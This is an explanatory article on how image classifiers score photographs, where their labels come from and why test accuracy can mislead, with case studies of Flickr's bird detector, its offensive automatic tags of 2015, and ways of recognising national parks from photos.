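# How Image Classifiers Recognise Outdoor Photographs, and How Far Their Test Scores Can Be Trusted

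## How an image classifier works and how it is scored

An image classifier is a program that decides which categories on a list, such as bird, mountain or sheep, a photograph belongs to. It does this by using the photo's pixels to give each category a score. Photo sites use classifiers to make untagged pictures searchable, and ecologists use them to sort the output of wildlife cameras. Since the early 2010s, nearly all classifiers have been neural networks, programs whose output depends on millions of adjustable numbers, or weights, that a training procedure sets from examples. Researchers compare classifiers mostly by test accuracy, the share of photos in a collection for which the program's answer matches the recorded one. The reliability of this measure depends on the photos and the recorded answers.

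### From pixels to scores

To classify a photo of a heron in a marsh, the software first shrinks it to a standard size, often 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel holds three numbers, for its red, green and blue brightness, so at that size the network's input is a list of 150,528 numbers.

The network transforms this list in layers, each of which computes new numbers from the output of the layer below. In a convolutional network, the standard design of the 2010s, an early layer slides small pattern detectors across the picture, and a detector's output is high wherever its pattern occurs. *Introducing*, a 2014 blog post by the photo site Flickr about its own bird detector, gives an example in which the first layer detects short lines, corners and arcs, and later layers detect circles and other simple shapes, then eyes and beaks, then heads and wings. Flickr's engineers wrote that the layers "might"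 pick out these things, which is the right wording because nobody assigns a layer to beaks. Training keeps whatever features helped to separate the training photos, and for herons, reeds and open water may help about as much as a beak does.

The top layer outputs a list of numbers, usually a few hundred to a few thousand, that summarises the image. This list is called the feature vector, or embedding. Two photos of herons should have similar vectors even if almost none of their pixels match. In the last step, the classifier uses the vector to compute a score for each category. It stores a separate set of weights for each category, with one weight per number in the vector. To get the category's score, it multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the products and adds a constant.

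### From scores to answers

Raw scores can be any size, positive or negative, and there are two common ways to turn them into answers. Softmax shares out a total of 1 among all the categories. If $s_k$ is the score of category $k$, its share is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Suppose a classifier knows only bird, mountain and sheep, and the heron photo scores 4, 2 and 1. Softmax gives 84.4% to bird, 11.4% to mountain and 4.2% to sheep. A photo of a bicycle, which resembles none of them, scores −1, −3 and −4. Each score is 5 lower, but softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the percentages are the same and the classifier labels the bicycle a bird with 84.4% confidence. As *Teacher-Explorer-Student Learning* (2021) explains, softmax measures how likely a known category is relative to the other known ones, and a network trained with it picks the best match when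 it should reject the image.

The alternative is a separate yes/no classifier for each category. Each score goes through its own function, typically the sigmoid $1/(1+e^{-s})$, which converts it to a value between 0 and 1 independently of the other scores. The bicycle photo then gets 27%, 5% and 2%, so a 50% cut-off rejects all three categories. The heron photo gets 98%, 88% and 73%, so all three are accepted, which is correct only if the photo also shows sheep and a mountain. (A network trained this way would learn different raw scores; these percentages only show what each function does with the same input.) Yes/no classifiers can therefore return several categories or none, while softmax always returns exactly one winner. Flickr used more than 1,000 yes/no classifiers, all with the same feature vector as input. Classifiers built for contests with one right answer per photo normally use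 softmax.

The 50% cut-off is a threshold that somebody has to choose. With a higher threshold, the classifier wrongly reports fewer birds but misses more real ones. The threshold can differ by category. *DOC* (2017), a text classifier with the same kind of output layer, has one threshold per category and rejects a document when every score is below its category's threshold.

Confidence is the classifier's score for its answer, read as a probability. This reading assumes that about 84 of every 100 answers given at 84% confidence are right, but nothing in the formula ensures this, as the bicycle example shows.

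### Training, and where the labels come from

The weights start out random. A training program feeds in a photo with a label, the category recorded for it, and computes a penalty, commonly the negative logarithm of the share that softmax gave to the labelled category. With the shares above, the penalty for the heron photo is 0.17 if its label is "bird" and 3.17 if someone has labelled it "sheep". The program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and it goes through the whole collection many times. As a result, a wrong label on an easy photo changes the weights more than a right one does.

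A network with enough weights can memorise its training photos, so its accuracy on them is little evidence of how well it classifies new ones. Researchers therefore measure accuracy on a test set of labelled images kept out of training. The usual measure is top-1 accuracy, the share of test images whose highest-scoring category matches the label. The best-known test set belongs to ImageNet, a collection of web photos in 1,000 categories. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, count 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images, with 50 validation images in each category. The organisers kept the labels of a further 100,000 images secret for their yearly contest, and the validation images became the field's standard test set.

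The labels come from three main sources, which differ greatly in quality. The cheapest is the person who posted the photo. YFCC100M is a public collection of 99.2 million photos and 0.8 million videos that people uploaded to Flickr between 2004 and 2014 under Creative Commons licences (Thomee, Elizalde and colleagues, 2015, *YFCC100M*). Some 68.6 million of the photos carry uploader tags, which nobody else checked. The list of top tags in *Large-Scale Deep Learning on the YFCC100M Dataset* (Ni, Pearce and colleagues, 2015) begins with "square" and "iphoneography", neither of which describes what is in a picture. *Tag Prediction at Flickr* (2016) traces both tags to apps such as Instagram, which attached them to every photo they uploaded.

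Tags that do name a thing are right only somewhat more often than not. *Image Classification and Retrieval from User-Supplied Tags* (2014) compared the tags on 269,642 Flickr photos with student annotators' judgements for 81 concepts, and found that a tag had a 62% chance of being true. This figure is only a rough guide, because some "false" tags used a word in a different sense from the annotators, and the photos came from keyword searches, so they were not a representative sample of Flickr. Missing tags also cause errors. If the uploader tagged the heron photo only "holiday", a training program that relies on the tags alone will treat it as a photo without a bird.

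To label ImageNet, the team queried several image search engines with each category's name and synonyms, in English and in translation. They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to compare the resulting photos with a definition of the category and mark those that contained the thing defined. At least ten people voted on a first sample from each category, and the team used those votes to decide how much agreement the rest would need. For example, "Burmese cat" takes more votes than "cat". Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images by hand and found 5 errors, or 99.7% correct. Later checks have produced far lower figures. Collecting more votes would not fix another problem, which is that workers confirmed or rejected only one proposed name. A photo of a heron beside a boat therefore carries a single label, and which one depends on the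 search that found it.

Some categories need labels from experts, which are more trustworthy than those from uploaders or crowds but also scarcer. When Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) relabelled 625 of the ImageNet categories for *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, they left out most of the fine-grained wildlife categories, because earlier attempts had shown that these are hard to label without specialist knowledge. For the weasel family, they used expert labels.

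### Classifying with words

The classifiers described so far can only use the categories they were trained on. A vision-language model is trained on images together with text and can be given its categories in words. CLIP, the model that made this approach popular, was trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*). One of its two networks turns an image into a vector, and the other turns a text into a vector of the same length. Training used 32,768 pairs at a time and adjusted both networks so that each image's vector was close to the vector of its own text and far from the vectors of all the other texts.

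To classify the heron, CLIP computes a vector for a sentence describing each candidate category ("A photo of a bird.", "A photo of a sheep.") and picks the sentence whose vector is closest to the image's. This is called "zero-shot" classification because it uses no labelled examples from the test collection. CLIP reached 76.2% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet this way, matching a well-known network trained on all 1.28 million ImageNet photos. Accuracy also depends on how the categories are worded. For example, ImageNet has separate categories for the bird and the machine called a crane, and the word "crane" alone is ambiguous between them. Putting the category names into the sentence "A photo of a …" raised accuracy by 1.3 points, and averaging across 80 such sentences added another 3.5.

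CLIP also ends in a softmax, so it too must pick something from the list, and its percentages need even more care. It measures closeness by cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1, and divides this by a constant before applying softmax. *Localized Conformal Prediction for Image Classification with Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives 0.01 as the constant's typical value. If the heron photo has similarity 0.30 with "bird", 0.27 with "mountain" and 0.25 with "sheep", dividing by 0.01 gives 30, 27 and 25, and softmax then gives 95% for bird, although its similarity was only 0.03 higher than mountain's. A different constant would give a different percentage but the same winner.

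Chat models that accept images are another sort of vision-language model. They classify a photo by answering a question about it, and their accuracy depends heavily on the form of the question. Kisel and colleagues tested five such models on ImageNet photos in three formats: a free answer, which a program then matched to the nearest category name; a choice of four names; and the full list of 1,000 names. On the original labels for their 625 categories, the open model LLaVA-OneVision scored 43.4% with the full list and 62.0% with free answers. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, did better with the list, scoring 75.4% compared with 70.9% for free answers. One problem with the list is that models sometimes reply with a name that is not on it, which earlier studies marked wrong. Mapping these replies to the nearest listed name raised LLaVA-OneVision's score to 52.7%, with no change to the model.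 Choosing from four names is easier than either of the other formats, but how much easier depends on the wrong options. When Kisel and colleagues used wrong options that a strong classifier tends to confuse with the right answer, accuracy was 10 to 15% lower than with random ones.

Some researchers word their question so that it requires a choice of class, as softmax does. The instruction in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) includes the line "If uncertain, guess the most likely class."

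### Why a test score may not carry over

Top-1 accuracy suits a test in which every photo has one label and every category is equally common. Precision and recall are better measures for a search for birds in a photo stream. Precision is the share of "bird" answers that are right, and recall is the share of bird photos that the system finds.

Suppose a stream holds 10,000 photos, of which 500 show a bird. A detector finds 90% of the bird photos and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It therefore labels 450 photos "bird" correctly and 475 of the other 9,500 incorrectly. Its precision is 450 out of 925, or about 49%, so more than half of the photos it labels "bird" show something else. Accuracy does not reflect this problem, because the detector is still right about 9,475 photos, or 94.75%. A program that answered "no bird" every time would score 95%.

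The detector's precision changes because birds are more or less common, not because the detector is faulty. In the table, recall stays at 90% and the false-alarm rate at 5%, while only the share of bird photos among the 10,000 varies.

| Share of photos with a bird | Right "bird" answers | Wrong "bird" answers | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (balanced test set) | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| 5% | 450 | 475 | 49% |
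| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |

The last row is plausible. When Thomee and colleagues ran Flickr's classifiers over YFCC100M, the "animal" classifier tagged 2.3 million photos, about 2.3% of the total, and birds can account for only part of that. They had tuned the classifiers to at least 90% precision on a held-out test set, but that figure applies to the test set's mix of photos.

Test sets often contain too many positives because, as Brabec and Machlica (2018) point out in *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems*, people who collect data on something rare tend to keep every example of it and thin out the rest. They also give a correction that needs only an estimate of the true share of positives. It multiplies the number of correct positive answers by the true share of positives divided by their share in the test set, and the number of wrong positive answers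 by the same ratio for negatives. For the balanced test in the table and a true share of 5%, this gives 4,500 × 0.1 = 450 correct and 250 × 1.9 = 475 wrong, the same numbers as above.

In *Prevalence Determines Precision*, Huang, Wan and Ou (2026) measured the effect on real data, using share-index futures rather than images. Their detector looked for price jumps caused by official announcements, and they checked its results against the official calendar. Precision averaged 95.5% on two sets of dates where nearly every candidate was a real announcement, but was 18.3% on a third set where about one in ten was. The standard formula predicted 17.7% for the third set, using that set's share of real events and the detector's recall on it.

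The formula needed that set's own recall because recall had changed too. According to the paper's counts, the detector caught 90% of the real events in one set but only about two thirds in each of the others. Recall and the false-alarm rate carry over to new photos only when the birds look like those in the test and the photos without birds look like the test's photos without birds. Any difference between the images a system trained on and those it gets in use is called distribution shift. A change in how common birds are is a mild form that arithmetic can correct. But if the new camera photographs herons at dusk, half hidden by reeds, recall may drop by any amount, and someone has to label a sample of the new photos to measure the drop, because reweighting the old test counts will not show it.

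## Flickr's bird detector and its automatic tags

In September 2014, the webcomic xkcd published a strip called "Tasks", in which a man asks a programmer for an app that checks whether each photo was taken in a national park and whether it shows a bird. She says the first check is an easy map lookup that will take her a few hours, but the second will require a research team and five years. According to a note attached to the strip, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, gave a couple of undergraduates a summer in the 1960s to make a computer with a camera identify the objects in a scene.

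The strip was slightly out of date when it appeared. In *Improving Photo Search*, Rosenberg (2013) describes how Google used the type of network that had won the 2012 ImageNet contest to build a search of users' own unlabelled photos in a little over six months. His team began with about 2,000 categories and launched with the 1,100 on which the classifiers were most precise.

Flickr answered the comic within a month with a website called Park or Bird, which PetaPixel's *Flickr Responds to XKCD Challenge* (2014) covered on 21 October. The site told visitors whether a photo was taken in a park and whether it showed a bird. It answered the park question by checking whether the GPS coordinates stored in the photo file fell inside the US National Park System. This was as easy as the programmer had said, if the camera had recorded coordinates. Fewer than half of the photos in YFCC100M, the public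 Flickr collection, have them, and recognising a park without them is much harder. To detect birds, the site used one of the more than 1,000 yes/no classifiers that Flickr had built on top of its deep network.

In its announcement, Flickr called itself "pretty good" at recognising birds but gave no accuracy figure, test set or threshold. It also did not explain where the labels for its millions of training images came from. Anyone could try the site on a few photos, but nobody outside the company could work out its precision or recall. The announcement does show that by 2014 the programmer's estimate was too long. Flickr did have a research team, and by then it had spent about a year on the 1,000 categories.

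Flickr built the bird site on an existing system. Rob Hess, an engineer on the team, told The Next Web (*National park or bird?*, 2014) that every photo uploaded to Flickr already went through the same recognition system to improve search. By Flickr's own count, nearly a third of the items in YFCC100M have no uploader tags, so a search that relies on tags can't find them. Popular tags include "nikon", "travel" and "usa", which are little help in finding a heron.

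### Learning from tags that people left out

Flickr published much more about a later system. *Tag Prediction at Flickr*, a 2016 paper by Kofi Boakye and colleagues, describes a new network and a new list of tags, so its results don't apply to Park or Bird, or to the tags that users saw in 2015. However, it is the best account of the problems common to all three systems.

Boakye's team first had to decide which tags to predict. Web search companies can learn what people want from the results they click on, but in 2016 few people knew they could search their own photos by content, so there were few clicks to study. The team used tags instead, assuming that someone who tags a photo "heron" expects to look for it under that word later. They ranked tags by how many people had used them, because ranking by number of photos favours words that apps attach automatically. They then went through the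 top 10,000 by hand and dropped numbers such as "2014", because the photo file already stores the date, and place names, because GPS handles those better. They also dropped a group of tags they called sensitive, and words in other languages, to avoid training separate classifiers for "dog" and "chien". This left 4,562 tags, including some odd choices for a program that works only from pixels, such as "aunt" and "climate change".

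The training labels came from the same uploaders. Boakye's team found that the most common fault in this data was a missing tag rather than a wrong one. *Image Classification and Retrieval from User-Supplied Tags*, by Hamid Izadinia and colleagues, reports that across the 81 concepts student annotators had checked, when a tag applied to a photo, the uploader had supplied it only 38% of the time. The rate was 94% for "cat" and 2% for "person". People seem to tag what they find notable, and they rarely bother with clouds or buildings in the background.

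For this reason, a photo without the tag "bird" can't count as a photo without a bird. Suppose 500 of 10,000 photos show a bird and uploaders tag birds at the average rate of 38%. Then 190 of the bird photos have the tag and 310 don't. A perfect detector would flag all 500. If the tags served as the answer key, 310 of its correct answers would count as false alarms, and its precision would be 38%. A worse detector that flagged only the 190 tagged photos would have a precision of 100%.

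Missing tags also distort training. The heron photo from the previous section, which its uploader tagged only "holiday", had a raw bird score of 4, or 98% after the sigmoid. If the training program treats it as a photo without a bird, the penalty is −ln(1 − 0.98), or about 4.0, which is very large, and the program shifts the weights to make such photos score lower. Izadinia's team changed the penalty to allow for forgetful uploaders. They introduced a number π for each tag, the probability that an uploader supplies the tag when it applies. The probability that a photo carries the tag is then π times the probability that the bird is there, and the penalty for a photo without the tag becomes

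$$-\ln\left(1 - \pi\,\sigma(s)\right)$$

where $\sigma(s)$ is the sigmoid of the photo's raw score $s$. With π at 0.38, the heron photo's penalty falls from 4.0 to 0.47, and no score, however high, can push it above 0.48. The program doesn't need to know π beforehand, because it estimates π for each tag while it learns the weights.

Izadinia's team trained on 4.8 million Flickr photos, had the program give five labels to each test photo, and compared these with the students' judgements using the F-score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The new penalty is a sound idea, but it raised the score only from 31.6 to 32.3. The team gained much more by then freezing the weights and using some hand-labelled photos to adjust a single constant per tag. That brought the score to 36.7, slightly above the 36.0 of a classifier trained entirely on hand-labelled photos, and the team estimated that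 this method needed about 200 times fewer manual labels for the same result. The classifier trained on hand labels still did better in a search test, in which each program returned its five best photos for one tag. It scored 81%, and the one trained on uploader tags scored 71.9%.

Boakye's team took a simpler approach. They trained only on photos that had at least one of their chosen tags, so they didn't have to assume anything about what untagged photos showed. They used a softmax in which one of the photo's own tags was the right answer. For each tag, they picked the 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 photos whose title, description and tags matched it best. The problem doesn't disappear completely, because a heron photo that enters training under "marsh" still pushes the bird score down a little. The selection probably also favours photos in which the tagged thing is the main subject, since those are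 the ones people write about.

### The test on COCO

*Tag Prediction at Flickr* measures the result on COCO, a collection of photos, mostly from Flickr, in which annotators marked 80 kinds of everyday objects. The tag list included 67 of these kinds. The team kept COCO photos out of the training set and scored the network by mean average precision.

Mean average precision measures how well a classifier ranks photos for each tag. For the tag "bird", a program sorts all the test photos by their bird score, highest first. At each photo that really shows a bird, it records the precision, which is the share of photos down to that point that show one. The average of these values is the tag's average precision. If a test set had three bird photos, ranked 1st, 3rd and 6th, the values would be 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6, which average 0.72. A perfect ranking gives 1, and a random one gives roughly the share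 of test photos that show a bird. Mean average precision is the mean of average precision over all the tags.

| Network | First trained on | Then trained on | Score on the 67 COCO tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr's small network | nothing | Flickr tags | 0.459 |
| Flickr's small network | ImageNet | Flickr tags | 0.461 |
| Flickr's small network | Flickr tags | COCO labels | 0.637 |
| Flickr's small network | ImageNet | COCO labels | 0.634 |
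| Inception-ResNet-v2 (large) | ImageNet | COCO labels | 0.739 |

The first two rows show the paper's main result. With 4,000 photos per tag, a network trained only on uploader tags did as well as one that started from ImageNet's crowd labels. The difference of 0.002 is too small to mean anything. Starting from ImageNet helped more with 1,000 photos per tag (0.437 compared with 0.422), so more poor data seems to have made up for the lack of good data.

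In the third row, fine-tuning the network (continuing its training on a new collection) with COCO's own labels raised the score from 0.459 to 0.637. Boakye's team put this gain down to clean labels. Clean labels probably explain most of it, but the COCO training photos also came from the same collection as the test photos and were labelled by the same rules for what counted as a "cup". The experiment can't separate the value of clean labels from the value of training on photos like those in the test. More Flickr data would have closed the gap between the two scores slowly at best, since doubling from 1,000 to 2,000 photos per tag added 0.026 and doubling again to 4,000 added only 0.011.

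As the last row shows, Flickr had settled for a small network because it had to run on an enormous number of photos. The small network needed about a fifteenth of the arithmetic that the large one did. The team did not train the large network from scratch on the full set of uploader tags, so it is unknown whether tags would have matched ImageNet for that network too.

Scores were far lower on a second test collection, Visual Genome, where the network trained on Flickr tags alone reached 0.118 for 903 tags. Some of these tags must be harder than COCO's, but Boakye's team also noticed that the annotators had left many objects in the photos unlabelled. The test data was therefore missing labels, as the training data was, and some correct answers were counted as errors.

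### What a score of 0.9 should mean

Mean average precision depends only on the order of the photos by score. Adding 5 to every bird score would change neither the order nor the 0.459, even though nearly every photo might then seem to be a confident "bird" match. An order alone isn't enough for a product, which has to decide whether to show a tag on each photo.

Boakye's team wanted scores that people building other parts of Flickr could use without knowing how the network worked. A score of 0.8 for "cat" should mean the same as 0.8 for "flower", and it should still mean the same after the next upgrade. The natural choice was the probability that the tag is right. To get it, they took the raw score $s$ that the network had computed for a tag, before any softmax, and applied

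$$p = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-s-b)}$$

where $b$ is a constant for that tag. This is the sigmoid from the previous section with a shift, and it is the same single number per tag that Izadinia's team had adjusted. The shift is necessary partly because the training set had about as many photos for a rare tag as for a common one. Rare things are therefore rarer on Flickr than the network's training would suggest, and their scores have to come down.

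If someone had labelled a large random sample of photos for every tag, a program could find the best $b$ by itself. The team had only uploader tags, which don't contain enough information to determine $b$. In the example above, 190 of 10,000 photos carry the tag "bird". There could be 190 bird photos, all of them tagged, or 500 bird photos, of which uploaders tagged 38%, and the best $b$ is different in each case.

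So a person set $b$ by eye. The team ran the classifiers on 100,000 random photos that they had not used in training, and built a small web tool to display the results. For each tag, someone looked at photos that had been given a probability of around 0.9 and adjusted $b$ until the tag was right for 9 out of 10 of them.

For example, suppose a photo has a raw bird score of 2.2. With $b$ at 0, the formula gives 1/(1 + e^−2.2), which is 0.90. If the person looks at a batch of photos with this score and finds that only half show birds, the formula should give 0.50 instead. It does that when $s + b$ is 0, so $b$ must fall to about −2.2. A photo then needs a raw score of 4.4 to get 0.90. The person looks at the photos around 4.4, and if 9 out of 10 show birds, the tag needs no further adjustment.

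If they don't, changing $b$ can't fully correct the formula, because it moves the curve sideways without changing how steep it is. Suppose the raw score has to reach 6 before 90% of the photos are of birds. Then $b$ has to be −3.8 to make the formula correct there, and photos with a raw score of 2.2 get a probability of 0.17, although half of them are of birds. Setting $b$ at the 0.9 mark makes the probabilities trustworthy near 0.9, but not necessarily elsewhere. This is fine for a feature that shows only confident tags. It is less suitable for personal photo search, where, as the paper points out, finding everything may matter more than avoiding mistakes, and a product would want to use lower scores too.

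Small samples are another weakness. If a classifier's answers at some score are right only 70% of the time, a batch of ten will still contain nine or more right ones about 15% of the time. Some tags are also rare. A tag that appears on 1,000 of the 99 million photos in YFCC100M will be on about one photo in a random sample of 100,000, so even if uploaders usually forget to add it, the sample will contain only a handful of real examples. *Tag Prediction at Flickr* calls the process "cumbersome and error-prone", though the team still thought it was necessary for a product.

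### The tags of May 2015

On 7 May 2015, a year before that paper, Flickr relaunched its site and apps with a view that sorted people's pictures into more than 60 categories (The Next Web, 2015). Automatic tags now appeared on photo pages next to the uploader's own. The software tagged any scene, object or action it recognised, according to a safety guide from Yahoo, Flickr's owner. Uploaders' tags had a grey background and automatic tags a white one.

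Most of Flickr's automatic tags were unremarkable. CNNMoney cites a black-and-white photo of London's Tower Bridge, which got "architecture", "outdoor", "city", "monochrome" and "skyline". Within two weeks, however, users had found some very bad ones. The software had tagged a portrait of a Black man named William, by the photographer Corey Deshon, with "ape" and "animal". It had put the same two tags on a photo of a white woman with paint on her face. It had also tagged photos of concentration camps with "sport", and a photo of the metal gate at Dachau with "jungle gym".

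Flickr said that it was aware of inaccurate tags and was working on a fix. *Flickr’s auto-tagging feature goes awry, accidentally tags black people as apes* (Griffin, 2015) quotes a spokesperson who admitted that there would be mistakes and said that the algorithm would learn whenever a user deleted a wrong tag. To reassure users about privacy, the spokesperson also stressed that tagging was fully automatic and that no employee looked at people's photos to tag them. Privacy was a real concern, and *Flickr Robots Auto-Tag Every Photo, Auto-Annoy Users* (Consumerist, 2015) quotes a user who felt "violated" that the software had tagged photos shared only with friends and family. Because tagging was fully automatic, however, nobody at Flickr saw the tags before the public did.

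Flickr's first repairs were cruder than having the tagger learn from its errors. Imaging Resource's *Flickr faces backlash after new system tags concentration camps ‘jungle gyms’* (2015) noted that by 20 May the word "ape" seemed to have gone from the tagger's vocabulary altogether, and "sport" no longer appeared on the camp photos. Removing a word works immediately on every photo, but pictures of actual apes lose the tag too. CNNMoney found that both portraits had been corrected but the camp photos still had errors. In December, its *Flickr labeled photos with racist and offensive tags* (2015) reported that Flickr had fixed the issues.

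Learning from deletions is a weak defence against this sort of error. Somebody has to see the tag first, often the person it insults, and deleting it adds only one corrected photo to a training set of millions. Flickr later weakened the signal further by making automatic tags harder to delete. RBA's *Flickr no longer allows easy deletion of automatic tags* describes how the small cross for deleting a tag disappeared from the automatic ones. Users could hide all automatic tags through a privacy setting, but to delete a single one they had to add an identical tag by hand and delete that.

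Two photos, one of them of a white woman, can't show whether race played a part in the mistake, although CNNMoney suggested that the algorithm was not taking skin colour into account. The software could mistake people of every colour for apes and still do so several times as often with Black people. Finding out would require collecting portraits of Black and white people and counting the "ape" tags in each group, and Flickr's statement included no such count. Google's photo service made a similar mistake the same year, tagging Black people as "gorillas", and Techdirt recounts that a Google engineer, Yonatan Zunger, mentioned earlier trouble with people of all races being tagged as dogs.

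Some of these mistakes were visually understandable, since metal bars in a grid do look like a climbing frame. Two years earlier, Rosenberg had counted it in favour of Google's network that its errors "often seemed quite reasonable to people", such as taking a banana slug for a snake or a donkey for a dog. "Reasonable" here means that the two things look alike. How much harm a mistake does depends on facts that aren't in the pixels, such as what happened at Dachau or the long history of racists comparing Black people to apes.

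Average accuracy also leaves out harm, because it counts every error equally. Suppose a system puts five tags on each of a million photos and 95% of the tags are right. Nearly all of the 250,000 wrong tags would be harmless, like "bicycle" on a photo of a motorbike. If ten of them put "ape" on somebody's portrait, removing all ten would raise accuracy by 0.0002 percentage points. An engineer who watched only the average would not notice them. Mean average precision would not reveal them either, because a few portraits among the photos tagged "ape" barely change the score for that tag, which is one of thousands.

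One way to take cost into account is to let it set the threshold. Say a wrong tag does harm $F$ and a missing tag does harm $M$. If a tag is right with probability $p$, showing it does $(1-p)F$ of harm on average, and leaving it out does $pM$. Showing the tag is therefore the better choice only when

$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

When a wrong tag and a missing tag are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. When a wrong tag is nine times as bad, the threshold is 90%. For "ape", a missing tag does almost no harm, because the photo is only a little harder to find, but a wrong one on a portrait can be awful. If the wrong tag is 10,000 times as bad, the threshold is 99.99%. At that level, one would expect only one error in 10,000 photos, so checking the classifier's calibration would take tens of thousands of labelled photos with scores that high, which don't exist for most tags.

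It therefore makes sense to leave such tags out, as *Tag Prediction at Flickr* recommends. The team removed "sensitive" tags by hand, meaning those for which a miss and a false alarm differ greatly in the harm they do, such as "old" and "fat". One reason the paper gives for having separate, interpretable scores is that a single classifier can be switched off if it makes unacceptable mistakes. Both measures limit the effects of the network's errors without making it better at telling people from apes, and both rely on someone thinking of the dangerous word beforehand or hearing about it afterwards.

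The paper's own list shows how easily that can go wrong. The appendix prints what the paper calls the final 4,562 tags, and they include "fat", "elderly" and "ape", although Flickr had apparently withdrawn "ape" from the site a year earlier. The printed list may well differ from the one Flickr used in its products. But hardly anybody would have put "sport" or "jungle gym" on a list of sensitive tags, and both became offensive only because of the photos they were applied to.

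### A bird classifier in a few minutes

Beginners can now build the comic's bird check. Willison (2024), in *XKCD 1425 (Tasks) turns ten years old today*, called it "trivially easy" and listed several ways to do it, including CLIP and an off-the-shelf ImageNet network. He thought the joke's point still stood, because it still takes a lot of experience to know which tasks are easy and which are hard. In his view, language models have made this harder.

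*Is it a bird?*, a notebook from fast.ai's free deep learning course, shows how little work it now takes to build a bird detector. It runs six image searches ("bird photo", "bird sun photo", "bird shade photo" and the same three with "forest") and downloads up to 200 results from each. It labels each picture "bird" or "forest" according to the search that found it, and nobody checks the pictures. The program sets a random fifth of them aside for validation and fine-tunes resnet18, a small network already trained on ImageNet. This takes a few minutes on an ordinary processor and usually less than 10 seconds on a graphics card. Given a photo of a colourful bird on a perch, the finished classifier returns "bird" with a probability of 1.0000.

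It is a good demonstration. Most of the classifier's ability comes from the borrowed network, which had already learned to tell many kinds of bird apart. But the 1.0000 is almost no evidence of how well the classifier would do in the comic's app. Random guessing would have got this photo right half the time. The score comes from a softmax over two categories, so it rounds to 1.0000 for any photo whose bird score is at least about 10 higher than its forest score, whatever the photo shows.

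The photo was also an extremely easy test. It was the first search result for "bird photos", and the training set contains up to 200 results for "bird photo", so the photo may well have been in the training set.

The validation set is better evidence. According to the notebook, accuracy on it is generally 100%. If all the downloads work, the set has about 240 photos, and a classifier that gets them all right probably has an error rate below about 1.2% (with 95% confidence). But this estimate only applies to photos like these, which came from the same six searches as the training photos. Search engines tend to return large, sharp birds for "bird" and trees without birds for "forest", and a classifier could separate these fairly well by detecting whether there is one big object in the middle.

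The man in the comic wanted to check photos taken in national parks. Many of those will show a small bird in a large forest, which fits both of the notebook's categories and may not resemble either set of training photos. To test the classifier on them, someone would have to collect a few hundred, check each for a bird by eye, and count how many birds the classifier missed and how many it reported where there were none.

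## Recognising a national park: map lookup, scene type and location from pixels

The comic's programmer treated the park check as a map lookup. A national park is an area with a legal boundary, and the trees usually look alike on both sides. "Is this a national park?" can therefore mean three things. A map lookup checks whether the camera was inside the boundary. A scene classifier checks whether the photo shows the sort of landscape people expect in a park, such as a canyon. If the file has no coordinates, a geolocation program can try to work out from the pixels where the camera was.

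### Looking up the coordinates

A digital map stores a park's boundary as a polygon, a list of corner points joined by straight lines. To check whether a photo was taken inside the park, a program can draw a line from the photo's coordinates in any direction and count how many times it crosses the boundary. An odd number of crossings means the photo was taken inside the park, and an even number means it was taken outside. This method needs no trained model or labelled photos. Park or Bird's GPS check was a lookup of this general kind.

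The map lookup's weakness is that it needs coordinates, which fewer than half of the photos in YFCC100M have. That figure probably overstates the share on Flickr, because Thomee and colleagues included as many photos with coordinates as they could. For photos without coordinates, the lookup can only return "unknown".

Coordinates can also be wrong. Some come from a GPS receiver, and uploaders enter others by hand. Weyand, Kostrikov and Philbin (2016), in *PlaNet*, warn that the positions stored in photo files may be off by several hundred metres. An error of 300 metres can change whether a photo counts as inside the park only if it was taken within 300 metres of the boundary. In a circular park with a radius of 20 km, the 300-metre strip inside the boundary is 3% of the area, but with a radius of 2 km it is 28%. The strip's share of photos can differ from its share of the area, because visitors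 don't spread out evenly and many take a picture at the entrance.

Even perfect coordinates give the position of the camera, which may differ from that of the subject. If someone photographs a peak inside the park from a road outside it, the lookup returns "no".

### Naming the type of scene

A scene classifier works like the classifiers described so far, but its categories are kinds of place. *Places* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2016) describes a collection of more than 10 million photos in 434 categories, built for training scene classifiers. The list of categories comes from SUN, an older scene database whose makers looked for words that complete the phrase "I am in a place".

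To find varied photos, the team combined each category name with 696 common adjectives, such as "sunny" and "desolate", and sent the queries to Google Images, Bing Images and Flickr. The searches found about 60 million photos, which workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then checked one category at a time. For "cliff", for example, a worker read a definition, looked at some right and wrong examples, and went through a batch of 750 photos, marking each as "yes" by pressing a key or leaving it as "no". The team mixed 60 photos with known answers into each batch and kept the batch only if the worker got at least 90% of them right.

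In a second round, with "yes" as the default, workers rejected 25.4% of the photos accepted in the first, even though every worker had passed the hidden test. A third round on a few examples changed too little to be worth continuing.

Some categories were still short of photos. The team trained AlexNet, an early deep network, on the labels already collected and ran it over the 53 million photos that had no category yet. It classified only 32% of its validation photos correctly, so the team kept just the predictions with a confidence above 0.8. Workers checked those too, and this added about 3 million photos. These photos may be more typical of their categories than the rest, since a network had to recognise them before any person saw them.

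For the standard benchmark, Places365, the team chose 365 categories with more than 4,000 photos each and set aside 900 test photos per category. The best top-1 accuracy among their networks was 55.2%. Top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as right if the label is among the five highest-scoring categories, was about 85%. Random guessing would get 0.3% for top-1 and 1.4% for top-5.

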